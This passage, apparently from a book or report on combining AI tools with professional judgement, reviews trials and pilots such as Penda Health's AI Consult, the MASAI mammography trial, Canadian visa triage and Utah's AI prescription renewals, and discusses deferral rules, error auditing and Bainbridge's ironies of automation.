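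The medical trials don't give a reliable figure for how much AI changes the time doctors take. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with a margin of error of more than four minutes either way.

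### On request or unasked

Advice given only on request doesn't interrupt people or take their time unless they ask for it. But people ask when they feel unsure, and many mistakes happen when they feel confident. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and credited an AI tool that checks her work. A specialist confirmed the defect.

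Her employer, Penda Health, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda introduced the first version of the tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. An officer who wanted advice had to press a button during the visit, choose what she wanted feedback on and read the response.

Officers used this version in only about 60% of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, attribute this to officers having to interrupt a visit to ask for advice. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of the tool's responses, gave 85 one of the top two marks out of five, and found none unsafe. But officers often didn't act on correct advice even when they had asked for it.

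The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background. When the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- **Green** means no concern, and the officer sees a tick.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern, and she sees a bell that she can open or ignore.
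- **Red** means a safety-critical problem, and she must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, although she can keep her decision.

Small details made a large difference. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that the clinics didn't normally fill, so Penda raised the threshold for a red alert. It added the green tick because officers who saw nothing waited in case an alert was still coming.

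### What the Penda study found

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits.

In the main period, officers with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that the share of visits in which raters found a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share in which they found a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

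Installing the tool was not enough to achieve this. During the first month, officers left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software ran silently and showed no alerts. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors that month were small enough to be due to chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each officer how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with everyone else's. The officers' rate fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%.

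A campaign like this can also encourage too much trust in the tool, because an officer who rightly ignores a red alert gets a worse rate than one who wrongly follows it. One officer complained that the tool marked injections red even after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A benefits office that ranked its caseworkers by how often they followed advice would train them in automation bias. It should instead review a sample of the alerts they overruled and coach them only on the ones they got wrong.

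The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes), and the difference was greatest in visits where the software ran many checks.

The error figures may be somewhat too favourable. The raters saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompted officers to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, and some of its staff were co-authors.

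Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that the AI helped patients recover. Penda had these answers for fewer than 40% of patients.

### The later trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial at Penda, with patient outcomes as the main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

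Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Failures were so rare that the trial could detect only a very big effect, such as a halving of the rate. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were again better with the tool. This time the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

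A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts, the most serious type of warning in the trial. They considered 92% of the alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officers' response was justified only 28% of the time.

Too little trust was therefore the bigger problem at Penda, even with pop-ups that officers had to acknowledge. Agweyu and colleagues gave officers no special incentives to follow the advice, which may explain some of the difference from the earlier study. A newer model than GPT-4o would give better advice, but officers would still have to act on it.

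### One answer or several

A tool that offers several options leaves the professional with a choice. Tutor CoPilot, for example, showed tutors three replies with different strategies. If the benefits office's tool suggests a single question about the missing payslips, the caseworker will probably ask it. The caseworker has to think about which explanation is most likely if the tool instead suggests asking whether the employer closed, whether the claimant was on unpaid leave and whether she put the wrong month on the form.

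The main drawback of offering three options instead of one is the extra reading time, which at ten seconds an option comes to less than seven minutes over 20 claims. Options can also narrow the caseworker's thinking, because she may choose the best of the three when the right question isn't among them. The Tutor CoPilot trial didn't vary the number of suggestions, so it can't show whether three work better than one.

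Listing options is less useful when there are only two possible decisions. A caseworker already knows she can award or refuse a claim, so listing both adds nothing unless the tool also helps her choose.

### Confidence that tracks accuracy

A confidence score is quick to read, but it helps only if it is higher when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity. One way to measure it is to pair right answers with wrong ones at random and count how often the right answer has the higher score. A result of 50% means the score is no better than chance at telling them apart, and 100% means the right answer always scores higher.

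Sensitivity is different from calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy on average. A program that shows 80% confidence on every file and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a caseworker can't use its score to choose which files to check.

Suppose a caseworker is right on 75 of 100 files. One program is right on 80 but always shows the same confidence, so the best she can do is accept all its answers and get 80 right. Another program is right on only 75, but a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one 86% of the time. In Li and Steyvers' model, she does best by following it only when its confidence implies that it is more likely to be right than she is. That happens on about 64 files, and the program is right on 58 of them. She decides the other 36 herself and gets 75% of them right:

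58 + 0.75 × 36 = 85

So the less accurate program produces five more correct decisions. The calculation assumes that the caseworker knows how accurate she is, switches at exactly the right point, and does no worse than usual on the files that the program gets wrong. If she were only guessing, the more accurate program would always be the better choice.

Li and Steyvers tested the idea with 110 people who judged which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy more closely, and in some conditions a less accurate AI helped more than a more accurate one. Judging dots is much simpler than judging a claim. The Douglas County teams also used scores far more crudely than people do in the model.

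An office can easily check a tool's confidence scores by sorting closed files by the confidence shown and comparing the error rates. If the error rate is as high at 95% confidence as at 80%, the office should hide the number. Research from 2024 found that the confidence language models gave tended to be 80–100% whether or not their answers were right, so the office shouldn't rely on a model's stated confidence without checking it.

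### Reasons, citations and evidence on both sides

If AI advice comes with reasons, a caseworker can reject it when the reasoning is poor, but a wrong answer can also come with a persuasive reason. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the harm. In another study, explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though some of the explanations contained errors.

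Citations have the same weakness. The doctors in the CORA study judged whether each source supported the system's answer before giving their final answers. The table shows what they did when either the doctor or CORA, but not both, had been right at first.

| | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
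| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Doctors were more willing to accept good advice, and much less able to resist bad advice, when its sources seemed supportive. The second row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are rough, and the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive sources. Still, Chanda and colleagues show that checking whether a source supports an answer isn't the same as checking whether the answer is right. For example, a guideline can support a treatment that is wrong for a particular patient.

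In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) proposes that software should present evidence for and against the possibilities a person is considering, without recommending one, and let the person reach the conclusion. He calls this evaluative AI.

If the caseworker asks about "good cause" for the late benefit claim, the software could list the hospital letter and the date of the mother's death as evidence for it, and a note that the claimant phoned about a different benefit in the same week as evidence against it. It wouldn't recommend accepting or refusing the claim, so she would have to weigh the evidence herself. If she had already made up her mind, she would still see the evidence against her view, which the Douglas County teams looked for only when a score conflicted with their judgement.

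This takes longer than reading a recommendation, and most of the extra reading would be wasted on clear cases. The office could use it only for claims on which two caseworkers might reasonably disagree. The software still influences the caseworker through what it leaves out. If it is much more accurate than she is, hiding its conclusion may lead to more wrong decisions.

Miller's paper makes a proposal but reports no experiment. The office could test the proposal by giving caseworkers the same wrong advice, either with only supporting evidence or with evidence for and against it, and comparing how often they reject the advice in each case.

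### Can human oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, he argues that the policies can therefore legitimise flawed tools and create a false sense of security. An agency can defend a poor tool by pointing to the caseworker who makes the final decision, and blame her when the decision is wrong.

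The evidence partly supports him. Workers at the Allegheny hotline noticed many scores that were too low, so oversight sometimes works. But a professional can do better with a tool and still be bad at overseeing it, as happened in the CORA study. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors reached the right answer in 31 of those, about a third. They also gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so they added about two errors for each one they caught. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, compared with their 82.6%.

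An agency may still have reasons other than accuracy to keep a caseworker, but if it relies on those reasons, it shouldn't also present her as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes.

Before an agency adopts a tool, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the agency's case and reject it.

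To answer Green, the designer of the benefits tool needs to show how caseworkers respond when the advice is wrong. The office could give them 200 closed files, 40 of them with a wrong recommendation, on the usual screen, with the usual time per file. If they catch 30 of the 40, the detection rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The office must also count how often they overrule the tool when it is right. The test will probably overstate their usual detection rate, because people who meet an error in every fifth file stay more alert than people who meet one in every fiftieth.

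The designer then has to show that the tool is acceptable with the errors that remain. If it would be wrong on 500 of 10,000 claims and caseworkers catch 75% of those errors, 125 people still get a wrong decision, as does anyone whose correct recommendation a caseworker overrules. Someone senior should be accountable for these wrong decisions, since no individual caseworker chose the tool. Caseworkers must also be free to disagree with the tool. If an override requires a supervisor's approval and a long form while acceptance takes one click, they will catch fewer errors than the 75% they caught in the test.

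## Handing whole cases to the machine

A caseworker who reviews a tool's advice on 10,000 claims spends most of her time on claims that she and the tool would decide the same way. Her office could instead divide the work by case, so that software decides the clear claims from start to finish and caseworkers decide the rest. This is the main alternative to automating only routine steps, and it lets software make judgements when they are easy. For example, no rule settles whether a man with advanced motor neurone disease can reliably dress himself, so the sorting questions would leave that step to a caseworker, even though almost all caseworkers would agree on the answer.

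### When the machine should keep a case

Researchers call this kind of division deferral: the machine handles some cases and passes the others to a person. It should keep a case when its expected error cost is below the person's expected error cost plus the cost of the person's time:

p(machine wrong) × L < p(person wrong) × L + c

Whether the machine or a person should decide a case depends on how often each is wrong, the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of the person's time. Suppose that on a hard claim the machine is wrong 15% of the time and a caseworker 8%, and that the caseworker's time costs £30. If a wrong decision costs £1,000, the expected cost is £150 with the machine and £80 + £30 = £110 with the caseworker, so the caseworker should decide the claim. If a wrong decision costs £300, the expected costs are £45 and £54, so the machine should decide it even though it is wrong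 almost twice as often.

The switch comes at about £430, so whoever sets L decides who gets a human decision. Setting L is a value judgement, and an office that counts only its own money will get it badly wrong, because a wrongful refusal may cost the office nothing.

### A thousand claims

Suppose 700 of 1,000 claims are clear and 300 are hard. On clear claims, the machine is wrong 1% of the time and people are wrong 2% of the time, because people get bored and misread dates. On hard claims, the machine is wrong 15% of the time and people 8%, as above.

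| Who decides | Errors on 700 clear claims | Errors on 300 hard claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Machine alone | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Machine takes clear claims, people take hard ones | 7 | 24 | 31 |

The split makes fewer errors than the caseworkers or the machine would alone, which is synergy even though they never work on the same claim. Caseworkers also read 300 files instead of 1,000.

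This assumes that the office can tell which claims are hard. Each hard claim sent to the machine by mistake adds 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07 expected errors, so 100 such mistakes add seven errors and cancel the gain over having caseworkers decide every claim. Sending a clear claim to a caseworker adds only 0.01 expected errors and takes up some of her time. The software should therefore pass a claim to a caseworker when it is unclear whether the claim is hard.

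A real office could lose the gain much sooner. The machine usually sorts claims by its own confidence, so the hard claims it keeps are the ones it has rated as easy. If software missed the note about lying down all afternoon in the multiple sclerosis claim, it would process the claim as that of a woman who walks 200 metres, with nothing to lower its confidence. If the machine is wrong on 40% of such claims, each adds 0.32 errors, and 22 of them would cancel the gain.

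The caseworkers' 8% error rate could also change. With 700 fewer files, they could spend longer on each hard one and make fewer mistakes. But if managers cut staff to match the smaller caseload, and the remaining caseworkers tire from handling only hard claims, their error rate could rise. The gain disappears if it reaches about 10.3%.

### Learning when to defer

The idea is older than modern AI. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character because a wrong guess would be worse than no answer. His rule did not depend on who would deal with the rejected characters.

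In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) took that person into account and introduced the name "learning to defer". Their model learns from records of a person's past decisions as well as from the right answers. It may keep a case despite low confidence if people do no better on similar cases, or pass one on despite fairly high confidence if people almost never get such cases wrong. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained the model and the deferral rule together, which lets the model specialise in the cases it will keep.

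Later work made the problem more realistic. Alves and colleagues (2024) limited how many cases each person can take, and *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil and colleagues, 2025) lets the rule choose how many experts to consult on a case. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) also proved in *Who Should Predict?* that finding a good division of cases can be computationally intractable, even when the models are simple and a perfect division exists.

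Data is a bigger obstacle for most offices. To learn the rule, an office needs files that include a caseworker's decision, the machine's decision and the right answer. Researchers often get around this by simulating the experts, as Alves and colleagues did with fraud analysts, but simulated analysts don't get tired or distracted during the day as real ones can.

A simpler method leaves the AI as it is and learns only when to trust its confidence score. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested this on past British mammograms, so the results did not affect anyone's treatment. Compared with the usual reading by two radiologists, the system would have raised 25% fewer false alarms, missed no more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

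### One radiologist or two

The MASAI trial in Sweden did affect women's care. Two radiologists normally read each Swedish screening mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. According to Lund University, AI scored the risk of each scan in the trial from 1 to 10. Only scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

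Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In interim results covering about 80,000 of them, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the double-reading group.

Less reading did not lead to more missed cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between a clear scan and the next one due. According to epocrates, both arrangements correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections didn't come from recalling more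 healthy women.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation, because finding more cancers of any kind raises the percentage. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, 76 more than the 262 in the other group. Interval cancers fell much less, from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women according to HealthDay (2026), or from about 93 to 82. That difference could be due to chance. Radiologists would probably have found some of the other extra cancers two years later, when they would have been harder to treat. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. The trial results don't yet show how many were of each kind, though ecancer reports that women in the AI group were less likely to be diagnosed with aggressive or advanced cancers in the following two years.

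MASAI is the best evidence that software can decide which cases need more human attention. It isn't evidence for leaving people out, because at least one radiologist read every scan. It also doesn't show how much the sorting contributed to the results, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's marks on the scans.

### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

In *Beyond Assistance* (2025), the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue for giving AI and radiologists separate roles. They start from the finding that radiologists often gain little from seeing an AI's opinion on a scan. With separate roles, a hospital can avoid having to combine the two opinions.

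They propose three ways to do so. AI could prepare the case, for instance by pulling the relevant history out of a long patient record, and leave the interpretation to the radiologist. The radiologist could interpret the scan and then have AI write the report. Or the hospital could allocate whole cases, with AI alone reporting the clear ones, radiologists alone reading the difficult ones, and both working on some in between.

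When AI prepares a case for a professional, it may leave out information, as any summary may. Handing whole cases to AI depends on recognising which ones are clear-cut.

The Swedish trial also counts against a strict version of the proposal. Its radiologists saw the AI's score and marks on the scans they were reading. Rajpurkar and Topol want to avoid mixing roles in this way, but screening still found more cancers. The radiologists might have done even better with separate roles, but nobody has compared the two approaches on a similar scale. Separation makes most sense where an office has measured how its staff perform with the tool and found that they do worse than the tool alone.

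### A tutor who approves every message

Another way to hand over a whole case is to let AI conduct it while a person approves each step. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested this with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Eedi is an online maths platform, and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching.

When pupils in one group got a multiple-choice question wrong, they received a written hint. The other 74 pupils got a chat session instead, which the platform randomly assigned to either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a tutor. LearnLM drafted every message in its sessions, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before a message went to the pupil. Tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji.

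After a supervised AI session, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The 95% credible interval for that 5.5-point difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the AI sessions were probably better but could have been slightly worse. On a second try at the original question, pupils did about equally well in the two kinds of session (93.0% and 91.2%), and far better than with written hints (65.4%).

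The team counted five factual errors, or 0.1% of the drafts. But the review covered only the messages tutors had changed, so it would have missed any error that a tutor approved.

Nobody knew beforehand which three-quarters of LearnLM's messages could be sent unsupervised, and a deferral rule has to identify them in advance. The tutors' reasons for editing suggest how a rule might do this. Pacing accounted for 44.3% of the edits, often because LearnLM kept asking a child who already had the answer to explain it, and the child wanted to leave. Tone accounted for another 19.5%. A rule that passed a session to a tutor at signs of impatience might catch many of these moments, but one based on the difficulty of the maths would miss most of them.

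The trial had no unsupervised sessions, so we can't tell how much the tutors' edits helped. It also didn't measure how many pupils a tutor can supervise at once. That number determines whether the arrangement saves money, because if a tutor reading every message can follow only one conversation at a time, each conversation still needs its own tutor.

### Approving but never refusing

Many agencies that let software decide whole cases allow it only to approve. The deferral rule can justify this. Suppose the machine is wrong 5% of the time, an officer is wrong 4% of the time, and her time costs £30. If a wrongful approval costs £1,000, the machine's expected cost is £50 and hers is £70, including her time, so the machine should approve. If a wrongful refusal costs £5,000, the machine's expected cost is £250 and hers is £230, so refusals should go to her.

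Canada's immigration department has worked this way since 2018, when it began using software to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. In 2022 it extended the system to all visitor visa applications from abroad. An officer normally decides whether an applicant is eligible, which includes judging whether she will go home at the end of her visit. The officer also checks whether security or criminal grounds bar her. The software can find a routine applicant eligible, but an officer still makes that second check. The software can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, so every other application goes to an officer for a full decision.

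Software that only approves applications can still be unfair if it leaves more people from one group waiting for an officer. Suppose 500 people from each of two countries apply for visas, and all of them qualify. Officers used to be suspicious of applicants from one of the countries, so software that learned from their decisions approves only 200 people from that country, compared with 400 from the other. The agency can truthfully report that the software refused nobody, but 300 people from the country officers distrusted are waiting for an officer, compared with 100 from the other, and some will miss the weddings they planned to attend because of the delay.

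Automatic approvals also change the mix of applicants that officers see. If 800 of 1,000 applicants qualify and the software approves 600 of them, the unqualified share of those who reach an officer rises from one in five to one in two. An officer who finds a problem in half her files may start to expect one in every file. The 200 qualified applicants left for her to review would then be more likely to be refused than before the agency bought the software, even though the software itself had refused no one.

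Whether these people end up worse off depends largely on what managers do with the time saved. If the agency keeps all its officers, they could wait less than before. If it cuts posts, they may wait longer, even though the average waiting time could still fall because so many approvals now take minutes. An agency should therefore publish waiting times and refusal rates for the people the software did not approve, broken down by nationality. It could also mix some files that the software would have approved into the officers' pile, unmarked, so that being in the pile doesn't count against anyone.

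A 2019 Canadian directive requires federal agencies to assess an automated decision system's impact on people's rights. Das and colleagues point out that this assessment mainly takes place before the system is in use, when nobody has yet waited for a decision from it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state can temporarily waive its rules for companies that want to try out AI, and in January 2026 it let a company called Doctronic start renewing prescriptions for common drugs. The program covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

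Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for renewing a prescription with AI. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks a prescription database for a newer version, then asks her about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for up to 90 days. If they don't, or if the case is complex, it passes her to a doctor.

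So the AI doesn't make clinical refusals, but under the agreement a patient could still be turned away without any doctor hearing about it. If the software can't match the name on the label to the patient, it displays a message that it can't help, with an email address for technical support. This could happen to a woman who has just changed her name, much as a benefits claim can stall at the completeness check.

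The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes how the state is removing doctors' review in stages. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If this proves safe, doctors will review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and eventually they will review only a random sample. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in its first phase.

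The latest results cover the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| What the AI did | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 (91%) | 65 wanted more information first |
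| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 (69%) | 87 thought it overcautious |

The AI errs on the side of caution, as it should when misrouting a hard case does more harm than misrouting a clear one. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more cases. The system would then also approve more doubtful cases without anyone checking them first.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals on which the first wanted more information, and in 97% of all recommended renewals at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. This figure is biased in the AI's favour because the second doctor reviewed cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, but not the renewals that the first had accepted. It would be fairer for the second doctor to review a sample of both kinds.

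The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, makes a better comparison. It reports that reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe to use independently. A doctor who reads only what the AI collected also can't notice a question it failed to ask. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

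There is little other evidence so far. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team that tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

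Utah has set a pass mark for a second renewal pilot, run by the company Legion. Doctors can switch to checking only monthly samples once they have agreed with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail this test. The test could also miss rare problems, since an error that harms one patient in 500 has about a 60% chance of not occurring in the first 250 cases.

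In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. It argued that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years", as quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions*. This is a strong argument against treating renewals as clerical work, but a weaker one against this system because, according to Doctronic's proposal, doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, while the AI questions everyone. The published results don't compare Doctronic's patients with those who renew in the usual way, so they can't show which group comes to more harm.

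Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law who now sits on the state's advisory group, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* that companies may greatly expand a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a patient is injured. The state has since had the company revise its terms to clarify liability.

Officials had reassured the board in April that Doctronic's AI could not start new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October the state approved an AI from another company, Nolla Health, to start prescriptions for acne. The service has three stages of review by doctors. Acne is a cautious place to begin, but a first prescription requires a diagnosis, whereas a renewal relies on one that a doctor has already made. Doctronic's agreement rates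 are therefore not evidence that Nolla's system will be safe.

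## Checking errors and keeping skills after launch

After their trials, most systems get far less checking than Utah's Doctronic pilot. The benefits office then has to judge its tool and its caseworkers from samples and statistics, and the easiest figures to collect can look good for the wrong reason.

### What the usual figures hide

Caseworkers in two offices can have the same override rate but miss very different numbers of errors. Suppose those in each office override 20 of 1,000 recommendations, or 2%, and are right every time. In the first office the tool was wrong 22 times, so caseworkers missed two errors. In the second it was wrong 80 times, and caseworkers missed 60 of those errors because they seldom read the files.

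Planting known errors shows the difference between the two offices. Each office copies 50 closed files, changes the names, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and mixes them into three months of ordinary work. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The careful caseworkers in the first office would catch about 45 of the 50 errors, and those in the second about 12, or 24%. The second office can then estimate how many errors its tool made in ordinary work by dividing its 20 correct overrides by the detection rate of 0.24, which gives about 83, close to the true 80.

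Planting errors works only if they are as hard to spot as real ones, so the best ones copy mistakes the tool has made. In an office that decides 10,000 claims a year, 50 planted files a quarter is about one file in fifty, which is too few to keep everyone on alert. Staff should know that the office plants errors but not where, and the software must stop any letter from being sent on a planted file.

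A fall in the number of appeals can also be misleading. Decisions may have improved, or the software may be writing more convincing refusal letters that lead claimants to give up. Checking a sample of refusals that nobody appealed against would show which explanation is right.

An office should also check how the time saved is used. A caseworker who spends 55 minutes on each claim decides eight in a working day of 440 minutes. If a tool cuts the time to 44 minutes, she can decide the same eight and spend 88 minutes talking to claimants, or her manager can give her ten claims. Ten claims would shorten the queue but leave no extra time for claimants, which would break the office's promise if it bought the tool to give staff more time with people. The office should therefore record claims per caseworker and minutes of conversation per claim, as well as minutes saved. It should also plant errors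 again after any rise in caseload, because checking is easy to cut when caseworkers have more claims to decide.

### How many files to audit

An audit means that someone decides a sample of files again. If the true error rate is p and the sample has n files, the chance that the sample contains no errors at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| True error rate | No errors in 20 files | No errors in 60 files | No errors in 300 files |
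|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| 2% | 67% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

A manager who checks 20 files and finds no errors has learned little, because a sample of that size would show none 36% of the time even if the true error rate were 5%. With 60 files, that would happen only about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, when an audit finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of files checked. By this rule, the manager needs 300 clean files to rule out an error rate above 1%.

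Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice four out of five, a 5% error rate looks like 4%, and the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 60 files rises from 5% to 9%. A reviewer should decide from the original documents before she sees the first decision. The office must also choose the files at random, which the Home Office may not have done with its 203 summaries.

The sample should include a larger share of refusals than a random sample would, because wrongful refusals usually do the most harm and refusals are a minority of decisions. Suppose the office refuses 20% of claims and 15% of those refusals are wrong. A random sample of 60 decisions would contain about 12 refusals, with a 14% chance that none of them was wrong. With 40 refusals in the sample, that chance drops to about 0.2%.

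An office that samples this way has to correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall error rate. If 6 of the 40 refusals and 1 of the 20 awards are wrong, 7 of the 60 sampled files (12%) are wrong. But refusals make up only a fifth of all decisions, so the estimate for the whole office is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%. Claims that ended before a decision need their own sample.

### Testing again after an update

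A new version of the model can be more accurate and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. Suppose the old version was wrong on 25 of 500 closed files and the new one is wrong on 20, because it corrects 15 of the old errors and makes 10 new ones. Caseworkers may have learned to check self-employed claimants' files carefully because the old version often got them wrong, but they have no reason to look for the 10 new errors.

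Before each update, the office should run both versions on the same closed files and read every file where their results differ. It should then plant errors again, since people may check less once they hear that the tool has improved. The contract must require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version running until the test is finished. Clean audits from before an update don't count towards the 300. Research findings about earlier AI may not hold for newer systems either, which is partly why Vaccaro and colleagues built their meta-analysis to update itself.

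### Bainbridge's argument

Planted errors measure how well caseworkers catch mistakes now, but whether they can still do so in ten years depends on how much practice they get. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with people who supervised automated industrial plants.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is often the hardest part. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Something unusual has generally happened by then, so the operator needs more skill than ordinary running requires, but has less because they hardly ever control the plant by hand. Bainbridge also doubted that anyone can watch effectively for rare faults, since attention fades within about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

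In 1983, operators could often cope because they had learned to run their plants before automation. Bainbridge pointed out that the next generation would lack that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

If a benefits office gave its clear claims to software and its hard ones to people, a new caseworker would never decide a clear claim. She would have to learn what a term such as "reliably" means from disputed cases alone, and if the software broke down for a week, she would face hundreds of claims of a kind she had never handled.

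Research on pilots supports part of the argument. Margondai and colleagues report that automation leaves pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. This is a concern for caseworkers, whose job consists almost entirely of skills like those that weakened. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

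### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

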